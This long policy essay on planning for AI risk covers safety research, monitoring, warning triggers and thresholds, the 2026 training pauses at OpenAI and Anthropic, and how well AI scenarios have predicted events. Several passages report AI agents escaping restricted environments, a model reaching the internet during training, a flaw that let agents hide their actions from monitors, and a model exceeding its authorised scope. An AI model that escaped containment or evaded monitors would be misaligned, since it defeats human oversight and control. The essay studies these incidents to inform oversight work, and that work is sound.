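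Safety research is the easiest measure on Barak's list to defend. It clearly helps against loss of control, provided the researchers don't rely on a model they can't trust. It helps less against misuse, because criminals can train the refusals out of an open-weight model. In a future with concentrated power, its value depends on what the researchers study. Methods for finding hidden goals could also expose a model that is secretly loyal to one person. But methods that make a model follow its operator's instructions more reliably would help a president who wants AI tax inspectors that never leak information.

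Safety research could also speed up a race. Barak says that alignment research can be hard to distinguish from research that makes models more capable, and a company that solves a safety problem has one less reason to wait. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if it became far more capable than people can understand. A government should still pay for safety research, but research on detecting hidden goals helps in more futures than research on making models obey.

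The evidence for monitoring by AI is stronger than it was in the summer. OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack through its new monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this test already knowing what had happened, so a new kind of attack would be harder to catch. A real case in September is better evidence. When a model in training reached the internet, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

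The monitors can have gaps too. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes. Monitoring also needs a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored activity.

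Outside the laboratory, monitoring conflicts with privacy. Some customers want the developer to keep no record of their conversations, and Barak thinks this could become dangerous once models can design powerful weapons. He proposes letting only AI monitors read the data, with strict rules on what they may report and how long the company keeps it. This would work well in the misuse future, at least for closed models. In the power future, somebody could change the rules so that monitors looking for people who want to build a virus also report those who want to organise a protest.

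Monitored release's score of 4 against concentrated power depends on who controls the monitors' rules. The score may be fair if an independent body controls them and publishes every change, but if the president's office controls them, even 9 might be too low.

### What a trigger needs

Some measures are too expensive or harmful to adopt before there is evidence that they are necessary. For these, a planner can set a trigger in advance, which is a warning sign tied to an action. She has to specify what to observe, what value requires a response, who must respond and what that person will do.

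Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise any assumption of slow progress if AI systems complete multiweek software projects on their own or automate more than half of AI research. The people and actions in this table are invented, as is all of the last row, which comes from the hospital story.

| What to observe | Threshold | Who responds | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software projects that AI completes alone | Several weeks of work | Head of the cyber agency | Review every plan that assumes slow progress within 30 days |
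| Share of AI research that AI automates | More than 50% | Head of the AI testing institute | Ask companies for access to their internal models and brief ministers |
| Cyber skill of the best open-weight model | Equal to the best closed model of June 2027 | Health minister | Release emergency money for hospital patching |

The thresholds need more work before anyone could use them. AI would succeed at 80-hour software tasks half the time by about January 2027 if METR's measure doubles every four months, or by about September 2027 if it doubles every seven, the two rates used earlier. Whether that counts as completing multiweek projects depends on the success rate the agency wants and on how messy the projects are. The threshold for research is even vaguer. AI could write most of a laboratory's code while people choose every experiment, so a company could honestly report a figure above or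 below 50%. Companies also have reasons not to report a figure, since a high one might attract regulators.

A trigger must leave enough time for the action. In the hospital story, the open-weight model appears in June 2028 and the attack comes in January 2029, so a health minister who waits for that model has seven months. If patching takes a year, she should act when a closed model first has the same skill, in June 2027, which gives her 19 months.

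The right evidence also depends on the policy. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what a model can do before its release, and help for displaced workers on signs in wages and employment. But governments can't wait for those signs before setting up the system to deliver that help, because passing the laws and building the administration may take years.

Sarma and colleagues warn against treating such indicators as "trip wires" that set off automatic responses. AI has passed professional exams and many other milestones that once seemed remarkable, but no single one changed policy very much. Good thresholds are hard to choose in advance, and people argue about what they mean once a model reaches them. But if a trigger only starts a discussion, officials can keep discussing until it is too late. A deadline and a default would help. For example, a precaution could take effect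 after 30 days unless the cyber agency's head explains why it is unnecessary.

OpenAI uses a version of this internally. When its monitors report a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a central system called Control Room that can then stop a research job's output within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, all the jobs that depend on it are blocked.

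### What happened at the thresholds in 2026

The large AI companies have safety frameworks that call for stronger safeguards when models gain dangerous capabilities. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, given suitable tools and access, it can find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human help.

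On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that its coming model Astra might have reached that level. It required the strictest security for work involving Astra and began monitoring all use of the model with tools. Many Astra training and testing jobs had to wait until engineers moved them to safer systems. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, its first for any model. AFP reported that the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

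The threshold worked at least partly as it should, because it changed what OpenAI did inside the company before the public had the model. But OpenAI itself set the threshold, ran the assessment and decided that the new safeguards were good enough for release.

The companies also paused some of their work for various reasons. In reinforcement learning, which appears in the table, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Pre-training is the earlier stage, in which the model learns from a huge amount of data.

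| Company | What stopped | Main reason | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's possible Critical rating | Ended in August after two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned frontier run of reinforcement learning | The same | Restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A model in training reached the internet in September | Ended on 1 October after 11 days |
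| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next frontier model | More time for security and alignment | Delayed from November to January, and possibly longer |

Anthropic had also said in August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. OpenAI's listed pauses have all ended, but it held back the release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that this model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests.

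Incidents seem to have stopped more work than the formal threshold did. OpenAI's September pause followed an escape, and the attack was one of two causes of its August pause. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive denied that any safety or security incident caused his company's delay. He said the delay would last longer if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January.

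A pause needs a rule for ending as well as one for starting. During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company says the agents found ways to escape and reach the internet, and that this led to repairs before training resumed. It found no route that agents could easily use while hiding from the monitors. That is a reasonable test, but OpenAI chose it and judged the result. Anthropic hasn't said publicly what evidence in January would be enough.

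Barak gives three possible reasons for a wider pause: safety research can catch up, society can adapt, and the race can cool down. He finds the first most convincing. Governments reacted quickly to Covid but slowly to climate change, so they might not use the extra time. A pause on new models could also make companies compete harder to sell their existing ones before it ends, and could protect today's leading companies from newcomers.

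### How many false alarms are too many?

A good monitor can produce mostly false alarms if the danger is rare. Suppose a laboratory runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are dangerous. Its monitor catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It raises 95 correct alarms and 198 false ones, so only about a third of its alarms are correct.

Whether to act on an alarm depends on how much harm acting would do and how much it could prevent. If stopping a job does 1 unit of harm and stopping a dangerous one prevents 20, acting is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 1/20, or 5%. The laboratory in this example should stop every flagged job, even though most of them will be harmless. A government would need much stronger evidence to close every data centre in the country, because that would do far more harm than stopping one job.

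Planners can prepare several responses of increasing size. A weak signal might lead to a closer look or a short delay, which are easy to reverse. Two independent signals might justify stopping a training run. Passing an emergency law should require evidence that outsiders have checked.

People also start to ignore an alarm that is usually false. After 198 wasted investigations, a tired engineer may dismiss the 199th alarm too quickly. The Hugging Face attack shows the harm of responding too late to a real danger, since OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". A laboratory should record its missed dangers as well as its false alarms. If it counts only the false alarms, each adjustment will probably make the monitor less sensitive.

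### When the threshold moves

A company is most tempted to change a threshold when its own model is about to reach it. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026; Transformer, *The end of voluntary pauses*, 2026). Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

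One argument for pausing only with a significant lead is that if a careful company stops and a careless one doesn't, the careless one may build the most dangerous model first. But in a close race, when the danger is greatest, nobody has a significant lead, so if every company adopted this condition, none would have to pause.

Anthropic's later decision to delay pre-training shows that a company can slow down without a binding pledge. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" and reports that more than 100 staff are moving to safety work. But a company can end a voluntary delay whenever it chooses, so other companies and governments can't base their plans on it as they could on a rule.

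Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI began rewriting its framework too. In August the company described changes that mostly made its rules stricter, such as monitoring more of the training process. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such a safety case reverses the usual burden of proof, because the developer needs evidence of safety to continue, instead of stopping when somebody finds evidence of danger that crosses a threshold.

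Legislation could make thresholds harder to move. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes rules that could block training or deployment if a model's capabilities pass certain limits and its safeguards haven't improved to match. It also proposes making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor.

A fixed wait lengthens the development cycle by a larger proportion as AI research gets faster. If building each generation takes 180 days, a 90-day wait makes the cycle 50% longer. If automation cuts the building time to 30 days, the same wait makes the cycle four times as long. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). With a 30-day building time, that would lengthen the cycle by less than half.

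Altman and Brockman also want shared thresholds, but leave open who would enforce them. They suggest basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4. A lower value means better prediction. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make a model much more dangerous without changing its perplexity. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

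Some politicians prefer a fixed limit. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable. A ban would leave companies less room to bargain over their safeguards. But someone would still have to decide which models are too powerful, and companies would have an incentive to build right up to the limit.

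Outside evaluators can make the measurement and any change to it more credible. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The four firms could also check a proposed change to a threshold before it takes effect.

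Thresholds sometimes should change, because a test becomes too easy or turns out to measure the wrong thing. A regulator could let companies tighten a threshold immediately but require them to wait 90 days, publish their reasons and get an outside evaluator's opinion before loosening it. A company with a model just above the threshold would still have to meet the old requirements in the meantime.

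## How well scenarios have predicted and prepared

A scenario's accuracy does not determine whether it helps people prepare. Accuracy is easier to check, because a reader can compare the scenario with what happened. To judge whether the scenario improved a decision, the reader also has to know what people would have decided without it.

### Kokotajlo's 2021 story about 2026

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", which describes AI year by year from 2022 to 2026. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), by an outside reader, identifies 35 predictions in the scenario's first three years. Its published totals contain an addition error, so this table uses totals recalculated from the yearly figures.

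| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

Just over half the predictions were right. The share of correct predictions fell from 78% in 2022 to 44% in 2024, as one would expect when each year of the story builds on guesses about the year before.

Kokotajlo expected AI companies to earn enough by 2023 to recover their training costs within about a year. He also expected the largest training run of 2024 to use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and Grok-2, one of that year's large models, used about 3 × 10²⁵. For 2025 he predicted that companies would care less about making models bigger and more about letting them work longer, in groups he called "bureaucracies", which closely resemble today's teams of AI agents.

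Some of Kokotajlo's dates were years out. Astral Codex Ten points out that he expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in 2024 and AI to beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the essay with him and found larger mistakes. Kokotajlo thought new factories would ease the chip shortage by 2024, but it got worse. He also thought companies would turn chatbots into agents by training them on games, but they mostly used mathematics, programming and web research.

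Kokotajlo's biggest miss was his story's prediction that AI propaganda and censorship would become so effective that American liberals and conservatives would end up with separate internets. He told Collier that he was probably wrong, though he is unsure how much AI propaganda there is, because the people who run bot farms don't publish their results.

The outside grader also thought the technical predictions were generally better than the social ones. That is a problem for anyone planning defences, because the harm depends on how people use the technology. A ministry that relied on the essay would have been ready for AI agents but would probably have spent too much on fighting propaganda.

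The exact score doesn't mean much. The grader spent about an hour on it, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several marks after hearing from Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague. An AI model's marks for some of the same predictions differed from the grader's by an average of 0.75 points on a 0-to-2 scale, although the model couldn't search the web. People also disagreed about Kokotajlo's prediction that nobody would build substantially bigger models in 2024. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* lists it among his most impressive predictions, but Collier counts it as a miss, and Kokotajlo agreed with her.

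This essay is also subject to selection bias, since many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021 and we remember this one partly because so much of it came true. *AI 2027* is a better test because it was famous before anyone could check its predictions.

### How the authors graded *AI 2027*

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 with what had happened. For each measurable prediction, they estimated the pace of real progress relative to the scenario. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the overall pace at about 65%, so a year of the scenario would take about eighteen and a half months.

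| *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|
| The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | It reached 74.5% |
| The leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| Investors value an AI company at $500 billion in June 2025 | They did so by October |
| In late 2025, the leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its competitors | The lead among American companies was 0 to 2 months |
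| AI agents are impressive but unreliable, and agents that act as personal assistants don't catch on widely | Broadly correct |

The result depends on how one averages the predictions. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within each category first to stop that subject from dominating. If every prediction counts equally, the mean pace is 75% and the median is 84%. They had also published an incorrect graph of the length of coding task that AI can complete. Progress was 66% as fast as that graph showed, but 104% as fast as it would have shown if it had matched their model.

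The measure that matters most to the story, "uplift", fell furthest behind its predictions. Uplift is the amount by which AI speeds up AI software research, and Kokotajlo and his colleagues estimated that it had advanced at only 17% of the predicted pace. The newsletter Second Thoughts argued that this was the most important part of the forecast, and that the overall figure of 65% mostly reflected measures such as test scores and data centres. Kokotajlo replied that the low figure came mainly from the starting point. He and his colleagues now think AI was helping researchers less in early 2025 than they believed at the time, but that the help has since grown about as fast as they expected. Uplift is still behind the story, but the 17% figure understates how fast it grew.

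In August 2026 the group graded the scenario again. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts AI progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on the method, and uses 75% as its main figure. At that pace, a year of the story would take 16 months. The rise from the earlier 65% doesn't show that AI progress sped up, because the group had dropped the mid-2025 test predictions, including the bad miss on SWE-bench Verified, and some old predictions about computing power.

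They also found new failures. In the story, China combines its AI companies in a national effort in mid-2026, but the authors saw no sign of this. OpenBrain's security is good enough by then to keep out criminal groups and disgruntled employees. The authors doubt that OpenAI and Anthropic deserve the same rating, because neither is secure against its own AI agents. Their largest error was about how much the public cares about AI. The survey they had chosen showed no increase, though they suspect they picked a poor measure. They were closer on Chinese models, which are about six months behind the best American ones in the story and about four months behind according to Epoch AI's index.

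### What outsiders found

Authors who grade their own predictions can be too lenient, even unintentionally. Sarma and colleagues want independent organisations to compare influential models of AI progress with what happens. A few volunteers have tried this with *AI 2027*, but their grades haven't been consistently harsher than the authors' own.

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that essentially all the events the scenario had placed in August 2025 had happened by the end of September. Five months of the scenario had therefore taken about six months, or roughly 83% of the predicted pace. That estimate was too high, because the best SWE-bench score was still only 81% at the end of December. Another reader's *AI 2027 Tracker* follows 53 predictions and argues that the risks are arriving before the capabilities.

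Other forecasters made similar mistakes. Respondents to a survey on AI progress in 2025 predicted a year-end SWE-bench score of 88%, seven points too high, and underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to expect faster progress on tests. *AI 2027* forecast human-level AI before 2030, so its mistake on SWE-bench isn't very surprising.

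*SE Gyges response to AI 2027* objects that test scores are a poor guide to usefulness because companies work hard to raise them. In 2025, scores were lower and revenue was higher than AI 2027 predicted, which suggests that customers found AI useful before it passed the tests. Planners should therefore be careful about treating a missed test score as evidence that the effects of AI will come late.

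Vague predictions would have scored better. A prediction that AI agents would improve, for example, would have been correct but given a ministry almost no information. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland accepts that a story is more likely to be true if its author avoids taking a position, but he thinks specific guesses are worth making even when each is unlikely.

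### Does a good start make the ending more likely?

All these grades cover the period before the intelligence explosion. One reader of Second Thoughts described *AI 2027* as two stories, one of ordinary progress until early 2027 and one of a huge leap after that, and said the first does not imply the second.

How much the early record should change our minds depends on what the rival theories predicted. Suppose a planner gives an intelligence explosion a 20% chance. If the events of 2025 were twice as likely in a world heading for an explosion as in one that isn't, her estimate should rise to

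(0.2 × 2) / (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 33%

If the predicted events were equally likely in both worlds, the probability should stay at 20%, however accurate the story has been. Second Thoughts argues that the two views predict much the same events until AI becomes very capable. Lifland expects useful evidence before then, but worries that people will miss it because it won't be obvious.

Collier asked Kokotajlo how much the success of his 2021 essay should count in favour of *AI 2027*. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either", he replied. The 2021 essay covered the steps from programs that predict text to agents. *AI 2027* forecasts fewer years ahead, but its accuracy depends on more technological steps, including some with no close precedent.

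Counting correct predictions can also hide a single mistake that ruins the forecast. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Scott Alexander on an earlier forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. She was nearly right about how much companies would spend on training and how cheap computing power would become. But she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year. Alexander puts the real figure at 200%, a large enough difference to make her whole estimate wrong. The equivalent number in *AI 2027* is how much AI speeds up AI research, which its authors have had the most trouble measuring.

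Another commenter points out that nobody can yet check the story's claims about alignment the way they can check test scores. A company can report that its model behaved well, but OpenBrain would have reported the same about Agent-4 for a while.

### Grading a whole set of scenarios

At most a few of the scenarios in a contrasting set can happen, so the set should be judged as a whole, by whether it included what happened and left out enough to be useful. The British scenarios describe 2030, so nobody can judge them yet.

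Abdelwahed and colleagues ran this test on past events. They gave their scenario-writing program information about six countries as of January 2021 and had it build stories of up to five events. Of the 15 possible pairs of countries, five went to war in the program's stories. By January 2026, three pairs had actually gone to war, and all three were among those five. Five pairs chosen at random would have had only about a 2% chance of including all three. The program's shipping scenarios also included the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but not the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024.

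The researchers knew about the wars when they chose the countries and wrote the rules, so this isn't a fair test of prediction, but it is still a good way to examine a method. A planner could give a program the situation in 2021 and see whether any of its AI scenarios contain the events of 2026, although she would have to avoid using her knowledge of those events when she set it up.

### Did Shell make better decisions?

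Shell is the standard example of scenarios that worked. Abdelwahed and colleagues repeat the usual account that Shell's leaders had already thought through an oil disruption when the embargo came in 1973. This can be true even if the leaders did nothing differently, and Wack himself thought most of the company's critical decision centres had not acted. The scenarios also did not predict the war that set off the embargo.

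Shell grew from one of the weaker large oil companies around 1970 to one of the strongest a decade later, which its admirers also cite as evidence for scenario planning. Nobody can separate the effect of the scenarios from that of Shell's many other differences from its competitors, including its oil fields, refineries and managers, because there was only one Shell to study.

Shell made some poor decisions. Around the time of the 1973 oil embargo, it bought half of Gulf Oil's nuclear reactor business, which soon lost its orders and a great deal of money. A manager who correctly expects expensive oil still has to guess which alternative will be profitable.

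Michael Jefferson, who worked on Shell's scenarios in the 1970s, disputed parts of the familiar story in a 2012 article. The historian Jenny Andersson argues that Shell also used scenarios to influence how governments and the public thought about energy. If she is right, the scenarios could have been valuable to the company without improving its investments. Shell's experience is much weaker evidence for scenario planning than its fame suggests, though none of this shows that the scenarios failed.

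### What experiments have found

Experiments can provide the comparison that Shell's case lacks. In a study of about 250 management students published in 2013, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found that scenario planning improved the quality of decisions and reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently depending on whether the same option is described as a gain or a loss. However, the students were working on an exercise and did not have to live with the results of their decisions over ten years.

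Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) ran field experiments in which experts judged long-range investments before and after working with scenarios. The experts tended to judge an investment more favourably if it would be useful in the scenario they had worked with, and less favourably if it wouldn't. Working through several scenarios made them more inclined to choose flexible options, but didn't reliably make them less confident.

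That is encouraging if the situation calls for flexibility. But flexible options usually cost more or do less, and the experiment couldn't show which investments would turn out best decades later. The finding on confidence also adds to Tetlock's evidence against the common claim that scenarios correct overconfidence.

Kathya Cordova-Pozo and Etiënne Rouwette reviewed the existing reviews in 2023 and found many competing ways to classify scenario planning but little evidence about which types work. The studies are hard to combine because one team may spend an hour reading finished stories while another spends months writing its own, and both call it scenario planning. A government can't learn from this research whether a two-day workshop on AI will improve its budget.

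### Hurricane Pam

The Hurricane Pam exercise is an example from public policy, and what officials did is better documented. In July 2004, emergency officials from about 50 organisations met in Louisiana to plan for an imaginary storm that floods New Orleans. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) paid for the exercise. Hurricane Katrina struck on 29 August 2005.

| | Pam, in the exercise | Katrina |
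|---|---|---|
| Strength on reaching Louisiana | Category 3 | Category 3 |
| How the city floods | Water flows over the levees | Levees and floodwalls also break |
| People who leave their homes | More than a million | More than a million |
| Deaths | More than 60,000 | Between about 1,400 and 1,800, depending on the count |

The Hurricane Pam exercise came close to predicting Katrina's storm and flood, but its death toll was more than thirty times too high, partly because many more people left New Orleans before Katrina than the planners had assumed. The exercise was still useful, because officials needed to know that the city would fill with water and that thousands of people would be trapped.

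Participants in the exercise wrote plans for search and rescue, medical care, shelter and other problems, and some of these plans helped. Rescuers in boats took people from their roofs to the nearest high ground and went straight back for more, as the plan proposed. Doctors treated evacuees at staging areas on university campuses, which was also an idea from the exercise.

The next step was to move people from the high ground to shelters, but officials were still planning the transport when Katrina arrived. FEMA had postponed follow-up workshops because it lacked the money. Many people rescued by boat then waited for days on motorway bridges, in the heat and without enough food or water, before buses came.

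Sarma and colleagues write that planning for harder scenarios often produces tools that also help in easier ones. The boats support this, since a rescue plan for a storm that kills 60,000 people also works in a less deadly one. But carrying out only part of a plan can move the disaster instead of preventing it. A health ministry that pays for outbreak detection but runs out of money for vaccines would be in much the same position as an official with boats but no buses.

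### Have AI scenarios changed a decision?

There doesn't seem to be a published case of a government changing a decision because of an AI scenario. Britain's Department of Health and Social Care worked with three of the 2026 scenarios, so officials evidently found them useful, but no public record shows what they would have done without them. Congressional staff have played the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises, and Canadian officials took part in the workshop on national security, but there are no reports of policy changing after either.

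This is only weak evidence that the exercises didn't work. Governments rarely explain in public why they changed a plan, and the latest British scenarios came out only in June 2026. The best-documented change is still the one the scenario writers made to their own priorities while working on *AI 2040*.

Governments could collect better evidence about scenario workshops fairly cheaply. Each official could list the measures she would fund, in order, before a workshop and again a month later. If several departments want the same workshop, the organisers could randomly choose which go first and compare them with those still waiting. They would learn whether the workshop changed officials' choices, but not whether the new choices were better.

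### When a scenario changes what it describes

A published scenario can also affect people who never agreed to take part. In February 2026, CitriniResearch published its story of an AI-driven crash, and American share prices fell on the next trading day. The Dow Jones index lost more than 1%, and some of the payment and delivery companies that AI harms in the story lost more. Many commentators blamed the story for the fall.

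The timing fits, but investors had other reasons to sell, including worries about new American tariffs. IBM lost more than a tenth of its value that day after Anthropic announced its AI could help modernise programs in COBOL, an old programming language many IBM customers use. The memo probably contributed to the losses of the companies it named, but its effect on the whole market is much less certain. A fairer test would compare those companies with similar ones the memo left out.

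The fall in share prices doesn't confirm the scenario either, since it shows only that some investors took the scenario seriously for a day. But the fall could make the scenario more likely if companies responded by cutting staff, or less likely if it led a finance ministry to prepare for job losses.

For this reason, a disaster scenario's accuracy is hard to interpret. If *AI 2027* frightens governments into slowing AI down, its dates will be wrong because it succeeded. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the *AI 2027* team now forecasts what will happen if AI advances as fast as is technically possible. This avoids part of the problem, since a government's decision to slow down doesn't count against the forecast. But it also makes the forecast harder to score, because if progress is slow, people can argue about whether policy or technology was the cause.

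A more serious worry among critics of *AI 2027* is that a story about a close race with China will encourage the United States to race. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read the scenario. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

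In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's committee refuses to stop partly because its lead is only two months. A reader could reasonably conclude that America needs a bigger lead, which is a reason to go faster. The authors can reply that racing destroys both countries in their story, and that *AI 2040*, which they wrote later, recommends a deal with China.

*AI 2027* probably didn't cause Vance's view. In February 2025, two months before it came out, he told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. His answer to Douthat suggests only that reading about a disastrous race didn't persuade him that America could safely leave the race.
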